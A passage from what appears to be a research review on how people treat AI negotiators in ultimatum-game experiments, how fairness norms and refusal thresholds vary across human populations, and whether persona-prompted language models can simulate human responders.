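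The biggest gap in this evidence is that GPT-5.4 made almost no very low offers. Human proposers typically offer 40 percent in the ultimatum game, so the experiment mostly shows how people treat an AI that makes an ordinary offer. People might react very differently to an agent that had learned from lenient AI counterparts to offer 10 or 20 percent.

### GPT-5.4 as the responder

In the same experiment, when people offered GPT-5.4 less than half, it accepted 82.9 percent of the offers in the group with no human beneficiary and 80.7 percent in the other, close to the 85 or 86 percent that people accepted. GPT-5.4 received only the rules of the game, with no instruction to be fair, and still refused about one unfair offer in six. These results count against the strongest version of the claim that AI opponents hide norm violations, which holds that such opponents accept nearly anything, though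 Araujo and Uhlig found a model that does.

It also gave up points by refusing. Its usual counter-offer left it with 40 points, worth 16 after the delay, so it often turned down 25 or 30 points for a chance at 16.

But people and GPT-5.4 responded to different offers. People who faced the AI were nearly always deciding whether to accept 40 points, whereas the AI received a range of offers, many of them lower. To measure how often the model accepts each offer, Fu and colleagues tested it on every offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. The last column below adds what a proposer gets from accepting the model's usual counter-offer of 60 points, worth 36 after the delay.

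| Offer to GPT-5.4 | How often it accepts | Proposer's average earnings if a refusal ends the game | Proposer's average earnings if she accepts the usual counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 percent | 22.8 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62 percent | 43.4 | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84 percent | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98 percent | 60.8 | 61.5 |

GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every offer of about 39 points or more. People refused GPT-5.4's offers of 40 about 14 percent of the time when nobody benefited from its earnings. So the model was clearly more accepting than people at the one offer where the two can be compared, even though their overall acceptance rates were similar. A proposer who offers 40 would earn an average of about 60 from GPT-5.4, but about 52 from people who refuse 14 percent of the time, if refusals ended the game. An equal split earns 50 if everyone accepts it, so most of the apparent advantage of offering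 40 would disappear with people.

People and GPT-5.4 also behaved differently after a refusal. The model's counter-offers averaged 58 points or slightly more. People countered with an average of 27 points after refusing another person's offer and 19 after refusing GPT-5.4's. When people bargained with each other, 11 of the 15 rounds that began with a refusal ended with no deal. When one side was GPT-5.4, 5 of 38 such rounds ended with no deal if nobody benefited from its earnings, and none of 24 did if a person might benefit.

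These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem that comparing acceptance rates would miss. A negotiator that practises against GPT-5.4 learns that a refusal is a minor setback, usually followed by a generous counter-offer. A person who has just refused an offer may be much harder to win back. Tests with several rounds should therefore record how often the two sides still reach a deal after a first refusal.

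### When a person receives the AI's earnings

The third group in Osaka is especially relevant because commercial negotiators work for somebody. Each participant in that group had an even chance of being paid based on the points an AI agent had earned from somebody else. Refusing GPT-5.4's offer could therefore cost a fellow participant money. People in this group refused 3 of 126 unfair offers, compared with 18 of 129 in the group where nobody benefited from the AI's points.

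The most likely explanation for the difference is that people did not want to take money from a bystander in order to reject a machine's offer. Selfishness doesn't explain it, because responders in the third group had less money to lose by refusing. There was an even chance that their own points would not count.

Each group had only 26 people, so a few stubborn ones could account for many of the refusals. The difference was still statistically significant after Fu and colleagues allowed for repeated decisions by the same person. To avoid steering participants, the researchers never said outright that the AI's points could go to someone else, only that participants' own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. Most participants said afterwards that they had understood this, although many also said it had not much affected their decisions.

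Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, had already found that a human beneficiary matters. Their participants faced either people or algorithms, including one that imitated human behaviour and another that tried to maximize its gains. In general, participants treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, and explaining the algorithm made no difference. But they were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a person received the algorithm's earnings. Proposers can forgo payoffs by offering more, and responders by refusing offers. The effect of a beneficiary varies between experiments, however. In Osaka, when a person could benefit, proposers did not offer significantly more and responders refused less.

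A much larger experiment found no such leniency among responders. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games, including the ultimatum game. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two participants, who kept whatever it earned. Responders who knew whether ChatGPT or a person had made the offer gave the lowest amount they would accept in each case. On a scale where an equal split is 5, the average minimum was 4.17 for offers from ChatGPT and 4.12 for offers from a person.

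People demanded slightly more from ChatGPT, but only by about half a percentage point of the sum. With so many participants, even this small difference is statistically significant, though it would hardly change what a negotiator earns. The minimums were also somewhat more spread out for ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 1.62 compared with 1.46. This could mean that some people demanded less from the machine and others more, differences that would mostly cancel out in the average.

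A human beneficiary made people much more accepting in Osaka but not in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, possibly because of the beneficiary's connection to the offer. In Osaka, the money could go to a participant who had no part in that negotiation. In the ChatGPT experiment, it went to the person ChatGPT was representing, who in some conditions had chosen to use it. People may feel more justified in refusing when the person who loses money is the one the AI represents. However, Dvorak and colleagues found that people's prosocial behaviour was about the same whether the other participant had chosen to delegate or the computer had handed the decision to ChatGPT at random, which counts against this explanation.

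A seller who sets a bot's price limits and keeps the profit is closer to the second situation, so a firm should not expect its customers to accept its agent's unfair offers as often as people in Osaka did (97.6 percent of the time).

### When people are harder on machines

Other experiments have found that people punish machines more than they punish other people. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, published in 2025, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks had people play 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. When an offer came from an AI rather than a person, participants were more likely to reject it if it put them at a disadvantage and less likely to reject it if it favoured them.

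People were more willing to take advantage of an AI and less willing to let it take advantage of them. This contradicts both Sanfey's finding and the results of the later rounds in Osaka. The results may differ partly because refusing can bring a better offer in a repeated game. In Osaka, refusing did not affect the AI's next opening offer, and participants largely stopped refusing.

People can also refuse to deal with the machine at all. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) found in *For What It's Worth* that people gave up money to avoid bargaining with AI systems. Fu and colleagues describe this as a preference for human opponents among many responders. A firm could lose such customers before its agent made an offer, and a deal rate based only on negotiations that started would not include them.

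People's behavior may also differ from what they consider acceptable. Norm-elicitation experiments measure what people consider acceptable by asking participants to rate an action and paying them for matching the most common rating, so that they report the shared norm instead of their private opinion. In such experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, participants thought an equal split was most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision. But when the other side could not refuse, they rated a selfish split as less appropriate if a language model had chosen it on somebody's behalf than if a person had chosen it.

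In the ultimatum game, participants found it about equally appropriate to refuse a low offer from a machine and from a person. They found it more appropriate to refuse a machine when the offer was hyperfair, meaning more than half, possibly because the machine was giving away its owner's money. These hyperfair offers explain why refusing a machine was rated more acceptable on average over all possible offers. People therefore disapprove more of a machine's unfairness without thinking that it deserves more punishment. The ratings also show another way an over-generous AI negotiator can break a norm, although approving of a refusal is different from turning down a generous offer oneself.

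Some evidence also suggests that people blame machines less. In a poster, Zhang (2024) reported an experiment with 499 people, some of whom received an unfair allocation from an AI and others from a person. Those treated unfairly by the AI were less likely to punish a human wrongdoer in a later decision, which Zhang attributes to their blaming the AI less. The experiment did not measure whether they would have refused the AI's own offer, but it suggests that dislike of a bad deal can be separate from anger at a person. This apparently happened in Osaka, where people facing the AI reported less anger but refused just as often overall.

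Here are the main experiments side by side:

| Experiment | Game and stakes | What people knew about the other side | Treatment of unfair offers from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | Ultimatum game | Person or computer, which had no human beneficiary | Refused less often than a person's, but still often |
| Ozkes and colleagues | Ultimatum game | Person or algorithm, sometimes with a human beneficiary | Little difference in general |
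| Borthakur and colleagues | Ultimatum game over 21 rounds | Person or AI | Refused more often |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Ultimatum game, with one interaction chosen for payment | Person or ChatGPT acting for a person | Minimum acceptable offer slightly higher |
| Fu and colleagues, no beneficiary | Three stages, ten rounds, up to 4,000 yen to divide | GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody | Refused equally often overall, less often in later rounds |
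| Fu and colleagues, possible beneficiary | The same | GPT-5.4, whose points could affect a participant's pay | Refused much less often |

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is uncertain which differences explain their conflicting results. But none of the four recent experiments found that people generally accept whatever a machine offers. An AI counterpart that accepts any offer is therefore a poor model of how people respond to an AI, even if people are somewhat more lenient with machines than with each other.

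### Lower offers and exclusion

People can reduce an AI negotiator's earnings without refusing any of its offers, by offering it less. In Osaka, people offered 3.5 points less to GPT-5.4 than to each other. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, proposers offered 4.53 when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept and 4.81 when a person would, a difference of 2.8 percent of the sum. ChatGPT's earnings there went to a person, so a human beneficiary did not remove the gap. In Osaka, a human beneficiary did not raise the average offer much either.

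Another large experiment tested the effect of the label "AI" separately from anything an AI does. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Players did not know their own labels, so those labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently. Only 9 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the players labelled AI were really AI.

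Each group of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. The points lost value every second, and each player could win a bonus of at most £3.06. In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of £0.88 per round and those labelled AI earned £0.73, about 18 percent less.

Players labelled AI were in 83.5 percent of the final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for those labelled human. But being left out explained only 29 percent of the earnings gap between the two groups, and the other 71 percent came from AI-labelled players receiving less in the agreements they joined. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, they began by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI received less even in deals that all three players accepted,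 so a high deal rate would not have revealed their lower earnings.

Godazgar and colleagues expected the gap to shrink when participants believed the AI was acting for a person. They found little sign of this. The gap was £0.16 per round for independent AI agents and £0.15 for those acting for a person, although the experiment could not rule out a modest effect. A person represented by an AI might therefore earn less than if she had bargained the same way herself.

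This may not be costly punishment, because a player who leaves out an AI and makes the same deal with a human loses nothing. Players may also have made low offers strategically, expecting an AI to accept less. Whatever the reason, the owner of an AI negotiator earns less. A test against AI counterparts would measure this loss only if they treated AI and human opponents the way people do.

But AI negotiators don't always do worse with people. Chen and Huang's supply-chain experiment mostly produced results like those of negotiations between people, but Fu and colleagues describe an exception. When the human retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers obtained higher wholesale prices and took more of the surplus. The retailers did not resist enough to protect their share, so a test that assumed only that people punish machines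 would have missed the AI's advantage.

### Hidden AI and very low offers

Most of these results depend on people knowing that they face a machine. Dvorak and colleagues also tested some groups in which participants knew that the other person might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether that had happened. They behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate often. On an index of how much people's decisions across the five games contributed to payoffs, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards a known AI.

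Participants also delegated slightly more often when the other side could not see that they had done so, in 41 percent of cases compared with 38 percent. Dvorak and colleagues then showed decisions to 647 other people, who could tell which ones came from the AI only if they also saw written justifications. A firm might therefore be tempted to hide that its negotiator is an AI. Results from tests that hide this may not apply when people know they are negotiating with an AI.

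How much any leniency toward machines matters depends on the offer. Among Henrich and colleagues' responders, 56.5 percent refused 10 dollars out of 100. That offer earns the proposer more on average than an equal split only if fewer than 44 percent refuse. If people refused machines about a quarter less often than they refuse each other, the refusal rate would fall to about 42 percent, and a test with an AI that accepts everything would rank the two offers correctly.

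Given Sanfey's result, a reduction of that size is conceivable, at least for a computer that acts for nobody. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest it is unlikely for a disclosed AI that acts for a person, because the average minimum acceptable offer hardly changed. The Osaka experiment cannot settle the question, because GPT-5.4 almost never made such a low offer. The answer may also depend on where the responders live. Godazgar and colleagues cite evidence that people's responses to artificial counterparts vary across countries, though their own participants were all in the United States.

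## How much fairness norms differ between human populations

Until the late 1990s, economists had run the ultimatum game almost entirely with university students, and students in different countries played it in much the same way. It therefore seemed plausible that people everywhere would refuse about the same offers. If they did, a tester could measure one acceptance curve and use it for every market.

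In the best-known comparison, a 1991 study, Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo with about 30 pairs of students in each city. *Economic behavior in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich and 16 co-authors, 2005) describes the differences between these groups as small and says that students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, fitted the same pattern. *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues), an earlier version of the same article, reports that among students the most common offer is almost always half, the average is 40 to 45 percent, and responders refuse an offer of 20 percent about half the time.

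The first clear exception came from the Machiguenga, who farm small forest plots in the Peruvian Amazon. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game there in 1996, the average offer was 26 percent and the most common was 15 percent. More than three quarters of the 21 offers were below 30 percent, yet responders refused only one. Henrich then used the same procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles, who offered 48 percent on average.

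### Fifteen small-scale societies

Twelve field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in twelve countries, including foragers, herders and small farmers, to find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and the 2005 article reported fuller ones from 564 pairs. Players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's local wages.

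Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to 57 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in industrial societies. Refusals varied even more. These are the results for seven of the societies, from the 2005 article:

| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20 percent or less that were refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48 percent | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
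| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44 percent | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43 percent | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38 percent | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 70 | 37 percent | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33 percent | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26 percent | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

The last column matters most for judging a hard bargainer, but it is based on very few decisions. The Aché accepted every offer, but only two of them received a low one, so we can learn almost nothing from their record about what they would refuse. The Tsimané accepted all five of their low offers, but even if one in three Tsimané would refuse such an offer, five acceptances out of five would still happen about 13 percent of the time. The evidence that they accept moderately low offers is better, since nearly half of their 70 offers were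 30 percent or less.

Some counts also changed between the two reports. In 2001, Henrich and colleagues listed eight low offers among the Aché and two refusals among 13 Quichua responders in Ecuador. The later article lists two low offers among the Aché and no refusals among 14 Quichua responders. The broad contrast between the Hadza and the Tsimané holds despite these changes, but a precise rejection rate for most of these societies would be unreliable.

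In every group with enough refusals to estimate an income-maximizing offer, Henrich and his co-authors found that the average offer was higher than that, though only slightly so among the Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers in Tanzania. Ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain this well. It would account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if proposers valued an even chance of keeping nine dollars at about four cents. When the researchers measured attitudes to risk directly among the Sangu and the Mapuche of Chile, they found that both groups slightly preferred to gamble.

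Uncertainty about how responders would react fits the offers better. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times and worked out the best offer for each version of the responders. In most of the groups they could test, the average real offer was just above the highest of these 1,000 figures. The Machiguenga, for example, offered 26 percent, and the highest figure was 25. Proposers behaved as though the worst plausible reaction were certain. An AI negotiator trained to imitate human offers would therefore copy a good deal of caution and learn little about which offers people would reject.

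### Explanations from daily life

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players faced with an unfamiliar game asked themselves what it resembled and behaved accordingly. The Hadza share meat widely but reluctantly. Hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to bring meat home unseen, and people who don't share risk gossip and ostracism. In the game, many Hadza proposers tried to keep most of the money, and many responders rejected their offers. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and divide. Aché proposers mostly offered 40 percent or more, although no responder rejected an offer.

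These explanations are plausible but easy to come up with once the results are known. In the Aché case, the instructions may also have created part of the resemblance, because the researcher explained the rules by comparing the game to the way the Aché share the fat of hunted animals.

The Orma provide a better test because they played both the ultimatum game and a game in which each person could contribute to a common fund. They immediately recognized the common-fund game as a *harambee*, a local collection for things like schools and roads. Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in that game. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee. This suggests that a norm can govern one kind of transaction without applying to another, so a threshold measured in a game about dividing a gift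 of cash may not hold when the same person buys a motorbike.

To find a more general explanation, the researchers ranked the societies by how much people gained from working with others outside their families, and by an index that combined market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. They produced several of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. Together, the two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. Age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not consistently predict what individuals offered.

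Group membership could matter even between close neighbours. In one Ecuadorian community, Achuar villagers offered 43 percent on average and Quichua villagers 25 percent, even though the two groups often intermarry. The researcher paired villagers at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent and those in smaller camps 27 percent, although people move freely between camps.

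### Asking every responder about every offer

The first project measured refusals poorly in societies where proposers were generous, because hardly any responders there received a low offer. For the second project, which produced the 2006 study of costly punishment, Henrich and colleagues used the strategy method, asking every responder about offers from zero to 100 percent in steps of 10.

The study covered 15 populations and 1,762 adults across the ultimatum game and two other games. In *Supporting Online Material for Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) report 452 ultimatum responders, or about 30 per population. The sum to be divided was a day's local wage in nearly every population. Players had just taken part in a dictator game, in which the responders had no say, and the responders did not yet know what they had received. That experience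 could have affected their answers, but it was the same in every population.

Fewer than 15 percent of responders refused an offer of 10 percent in five populations: the Tsimané, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Samburu of Kenya, and villagers in Isanga, Tanzania, and on Yasawa Island, Fiji. Even there, as in every other population, refusals became more common as offers fell from half towards zero. Some fairness norm therefore seems to be widespread, though its strength varies greatly between populations.

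The income-maximizing offer is the one that would earn a proposer the most on average, given how often responders in that population refused each amount. In eight populations it was 10 percent, the lowest offer above zero, and in two it was half.

The minimum acceptable offer describes individual responders. The table below gives each population's average minimum and the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a population differed. The last column comes from a separate game in which one player divided a sum with a passive recipient while a third player looked on. For a sum of 100 dollars, the onlooker had 50 dollars and could pay 10 to make the divider lose 30. The column shows the average of the lowest offers that onlookers did not punish.

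| Population | Average minimum acceptable offer | Standard deviation | Lowest offer that onlookers let pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusii, Kenya | 38 percent | 5.8 | 41 percent |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 30 percent | 7.6 | 33 percent |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 28 percent | 19.5 | not measured |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24 percent | 20.4 | 10 percent |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 20 percent | 21.0 | 31 percent |
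| Hadza, Tanzania | 17 percent | 17.4 | 6 percent |
| Isanga, Tanzania | 7 percent | 10.2 | 31 percent |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 7 percent | 5.4 | 4 percent |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 6 percent | 13.5 | 5 percent |
| Samburu, Kenya | 6 percent | 12.3 | 19 percent |

Three of these populations live in Kenya, including the most demanding in the table, the Gusii, and the least demanding, the Samburu. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the average minimum implies an α of about 1.6 for the Gusii and 0.07 for the Samburu, so a single Kenyan threshold halfway between them would not describe either group.

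The averages are slightly too low because they leave out 11 people who refused every offer up to and including half. But leaving them out can't account for the differences between populations.

The Fijian figure is lower than it may look. Refusing an offer of zero costs the responder nothing and takes the whole sum away from a proposer who tried to keep it all. Minimums were recorded in steps of 10, so if everyone refused zero but accepted any positive offer, the average minimum would be 10. On Yasawa, the average among 34 responders was 6.47, with a standard deviation of 13.46. Those figures are possible only if at least 23 of the 34 were willing to accept an offer of zero.

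Accepting a low offer does not necessarily mean approving of it. In one game, the people of Isanga accepted very little for themselves, but in another, onlookers there would pay to punish anyone who gave a stranger much less than a third. The two games had different participants, so they don't prove that the same people did both, but the results suggest that an AI negotiator could close nearly all its deals in such a place and still lose business when others heard about the terms. The Hadza, by contrast, often refused low offers made to them, but few would pay to defend someone else.

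### Variation between and within populations

Henrich and colleagues found that differences between populations accounted for 34.4 percent of the variation in the minimum offers responders would accept. The rest was variation among people within the same population. The 34.4 percent figure excludes the samples from Ghana and Siberia, for which the researchers had no comparable data on wealth. Including them lowers it to 29.2 percent.

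This is a large difference between groups for a social science measurement, but about two thirds of the variation is still among people in the same population. A tester who knows where a responder lives has useful information about her threshold, but not enough to predict it.

Other information about the responders did not help much. Sex, age, schooling, household size, income and wealth explained about 16 percent of the variation when the researchers ignored population, and added only about seven points when they accounted for it. Across the whole sample, ten more years of schooling went with a minimum acceptable offer about 14 percentage points higher, but among people from the same population the difference was about five points and could easily have been chance. More educated populations refused more offers, but a tester could not count on the more educated customers within one population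 to do so.

### Offers that are too generous

The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea surprised researchers by refusing offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. Like many people in Melanesia, they compete for status by giving gifts. Accepting a gift, even an unwanted one, creates a debt that the giver can call in later, perhaps as political support. Until then, the receiver has lower standing. People therefore often turn down large gifts they did not ask for. The researchers think players brought this wariness to the game, although the game was anonymous and nobody could have collected the debt.

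Such refusals were fairly common. In the 2006 study, people in 6 of the 14 non-student populations became more likely to refuse as offers rose above half, and in two of these, around half or more would have refused an offer of the entire sum. Other researchers have reported refusals of offers above half in Russia and China.

A person who refuses the entire sum gives up a day's wage, and she cannot be doing so to make the proposer poorer, because the proposer gets nothing either way. Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot explain the refusal either, because it would require a β above 1, meaning that she would throw away a dollar of her own to reduce her lead over the proposer by a dollar.

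Henrich and colleagues tested whether the players who refused high offers had misunderstood the game, and found little sign that they had. Players with less schooling, or who needed more practice examples to pass the comprehension test, were no more likely to refuse high offers. If anything, people with more schooling refused slightly more of them. Confusion might also have led onlookers in the harder three-player game to punish generous offers, but they did not. When interviewed afterwards, players who had refused high offers answered factual questions about the rules correctly and gave reasons such as "it was too much, I cannot accept that much."

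None of these tests is decisive, but together they make widespread confusion unlikely. A generous offer is therefore not automatically safe. Some language models offer well over half, and they would get a perfect score on a test that counts only low offers as norm violations, even in places where people would be suspicious of such generosity. A buyer might react the same way to an unexplained discount, although these experiments did not involve purchases.

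### Markets, religion and community size

The second project also used better measures of what might make populations differ. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) replaced the earlier ranking of market exchange with the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. That share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana. They also recorded whether each person was Christian or Muslim, and how many people lived in each community.

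The researchers expected fairness towards strangers to be stronger where people regularly trade with strangers, and the results fitted. An increase of 20 percentage points in the share of calories people bought was associated with offers about two to three points higher, depending on the game. In the ultimatum game, belonging to a world religion was associated with offers about 10 points higher. Moving from no bought food and a local religion to all bought food and a world religion predicted an increase in offers of about 20 points, most of the range between the populations.

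The result for religion is much less secure. Few participants belonged to neither religion, and they were concentrated in certain parts of the world. When the researchers allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion disappeared, while the effect of markets remained.

For refusals, the best predictor was instead community size. In the model, the most common minimum acceptable offer rose from zero in a community of 50 people to half the sum in one of 5,000. The researchers argue that gossip and withheld favours are enough to keep people in line in a small community. As communities grow, reputations become harder to track, so more people have to be willing to punish unfairness themselves.

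This result depends on relatively few places. The Gusii and Maragoli had the highest minimums and the largest communities, at around 4,000 people each. The Samburu lived in communities of about 2,000 and had the lowest average minimum of all. Participants in Accra worked in small firms, which gave the researchers no comparable figure for community size, so they left Accra out of this analysis. The result is therefore weak evidence that people in a city of ten million would be stricter still.

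These findings don't establish causation. Trading with strangers may teach people to be fair, but people who are already fair to strangers may also find it easier to trade. The fieldwork is about two decades old, so if markets do change norms, some of these populations may now play differently.

The weak relationship between offers and refusals may be the most useful result for someone designing an AI negotiator. Across 14 populations, the correlation between the average ultimatum offer and the average minimum acceptable offer was only 0.14. People in a market where generous offers are common may therefore still accept low ones. A tester who has records only of successful deals cannot safely infer from them how likely people are to accept each possible offer.

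### How alike industrial populations are

Most AI negotiators will deal with people in cities and towns who buy nearly all their food, so differences between foragers and herders could be irrelevant. Roth's results from four cities support this. The 2005 article also cites experiments in which American adults outside universities played much as students do.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2004), the published version of the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, found that proposers' behavior did not differ significantly between regions, but responders' behavior did. The results therefore support similarity in offers but not in responses, though people often cite the work as evidence that bargaining is similar everywhere. The difference among responders matters for an AI negotiator that makes offers, because it needs to know how people will respond to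 them.

The cause of the regional differences is unclear. With one exception, Oosterbeek and colleagues could not link them to the cultural traits in standard international classifications, such as Geert Hofstede's and Ronald Inglehart's. In a comment on the 2005 article, Grace and Kemp reported that countries in the same data with higher public spending on health and pensions had more refusals and lower offers. They suggest that responders in those countries expect more equality, while proposers leave equality to the state. With so few countries, many other national differences could produce the same correlation.

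Newer work comparing countries has often used other games. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that a country's level of individualism predicted behaviour in several economic experiments after they allowed for economic development and cultural diversity. These included the dictator game but not the ultimatum game. Recipients in a dictator game cannot refuse an offer, so the finding supports the idea that industrial countries differ but does not show that their acceptance curves do.

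Students can also differ greatly in how they punish. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on 16 groups around the world, made up mostly of students, who could pay to punish each other after contributing to a common fund. In some cities, participants punished people who gave more than they did almost as much as people who gave less. Similar offers in the ultimatum game would not have revealed this difference.

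Students may also not be representative of their own country. The average minimum acceptable offer was 21 percent among first-year students at Emory University in Atlanta and 28 percent among adults in rural Missouri. The two groups differ in region and in the size of the sum as well as in age, but Henrich and colleagues left the students out of their comparisons because other experiments show that behaviour keeps changing until people are in their mid-twenties. An AI negotiator tested on American undergraduates might therefore have more offers refused by American adults.

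### Objections to the fieldwork

Critics of the first project asked whether the differences came from the people or from the experiments. Researchers did use different methods, with some gathering everyone in one place and others going from house to house. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community, players divided cigarettes because money might have looked like gambling. Responders there and at a few other sites faced low offers that the researcher had made up.

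The anthropologist Richard Sosis argued that such differences could explain the results. Henrich and his co-authors replied that half of the Machiguenga had played under each of two arrangements, with no difference in behaviour. The same researcher, using identical methods, had also found very different offers among the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and the students in Los Angeles. The best evidence for their reply comes from the second project, which used the same procedure and one script, checked by translating it back, at every site. Average offers again ranged widely, from 25 to 51 percent, and populations that took part in both projects behaved much as before.

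This reply is stronger for offers than for refusals, because most societies had so few low offers in the first round that there is little to compare with the second. The Hadza and Tsimané allow the best comparison, and in both rounds the Hadza refused low offers far more readily than the Tsimané.

A second objection is that players may not have understood the game, since many had little schooling and had never taken part in an experiment. In the second project, everyone had to work out correctly what each player would receive in two test cases in a row. Those who could not do the sums were allowed to move the money around and count it. This test shows that players understood the payoffs, but not that they believed the game was anonymous and would not be repeated.

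Sullivan and Lyle raised that problem in their comment on the 2005 article. They noted that secrets were hardest to keep in the groups with the most refusals, the Au, Gnau and Hadza. A low-ranking villager might accept anything from a superior, and someone who expected the other player to find out might refuse to avoid owing a favour. The researchers answered that age and sex, which largely determine status in these societies, had little effect on offers or refusals. They added that less privacy should make people more generous, but people in most of these societies offered less than students do. That is a reasonable answer about offers, but fear of a later obligation may still have caused some of the refusals.

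The researcher's presence may also have affected play, because players may have wanted to look fair, or tough, in front of a visitor they knew well. Researchers had spent between 1 and 75 months at their sites before the games, but the length of time did not predict offers or refusals. Among the Mapuche, Henrich compared four people running a different cooperation game. Players cooperated less when a Chilean man who was not Mapuche ran it, but the foreign anthropologist's running it made no difference. A company choosing a name, accent or dialect for its AI negotiator might see a similar effect, though the researchers did not test that.

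The researchers responded to criticism of their sample sizes. They said that their groups averaged 38 pairs, compared with 29 in Roth's study, and that small groups did not produce more extreme averages than large ones. These points support the claim that populations differ, but 30 people are still too few to establish any one population's acceptance curve.

### Using one threshold to judge an agent

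Suppose a tester assumes that people accept 20 percent or more and refuse anything less. An agent that offers 20 dollars out of 100 then earns 80 dollars every time. Among the Gusii, the minimum offers that responders would accept were so high on average, and varied so little, that at least 23 of the 25 responders must have had a minimum above 20 percent. The same agent would have earned at most 6.40 dollars on average from them.

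A stricter threshold creates errors with other populations. An agent that always offers 40 dollars, to suit the Gusii, would earn no more than 60 from the Samburu, when it could have earned more than 76 by offering 10. But an offer of 10 may still seem unfair to the Samburu, whose onlookers were willing to punish people for offers that low, so the lowest offer people accept can't also be used as the threshold for what they consider fair.

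A threshold fitted to a single population can still fail if its members disagree about what offers to accept. The average minimum acceptable offer was almost the same among the Maragoli (30 percent) and people in rural Missouri (28 percent). Nearly every Maragoli responder's minimum was close to the average, so an agent that offered 40 percent would rarely have been refused. In Missouri the minimums were spread over most of the range from zero to half, so some people would take almost anything and others would refuse anything less than an equal split.

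## Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

A firm that wants to know how its AI negotiator would do in rural Missouri or among the Gusii of Kenya could test it against simulated people, which are language models told to act as a human user or as a member of a named population. This option falls between using any AI opponent and recruiting people for every test. If simulated people accepted and refused the same offers as the people they imitate, a tester could run thousands of negotiations for each market at little cost.

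Developers have tried three methods of simulating people. A persona prompt describes the person the model should imitate. In retrieval, a program looks up text about the population, such as ethnographic articles, and adds it to the prompt. Fitting uses records of real people's decisions to choose what goes into the prompt or to retrain the model.

### Personas built from survey answers

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, tried persona prompts in the ultimatum game. The personas came from a paid survey that scored 1,000 Americans on 21 measures of behaviour, such as willingness to punish others and dislike of having less than others. Each of 1,000 copies of a model received one person's scores. Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out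 of 100. With personas, acceptance rose more gradually with the offer, as it does among people.

Kitadai and colleagues measured the improvement with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated answers would have to shift to match the human ones. For GPT-4o as responder, the 21 measures cut this distance by about two thirds. For Gemini, all 21 cut it by only a quarter, but just six cut it by almost two thirds, perhaps because the model applied a long list of traits too literally. Personas helped much less when the models played proposers.

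The survey participants were not the people whose ultimatum games served as the benchmark, so the match is at best between two groups. Kitadai and colleagues also took the offers for the responders from real games, where most people offer close to half, so the distances are less informative about very low offers. Several of the 21 measures are closely related to the threshold a tester wants to know. To simulate the Gusii this way, someone would first have to survey a large number of Gusii about fairness and punishment.

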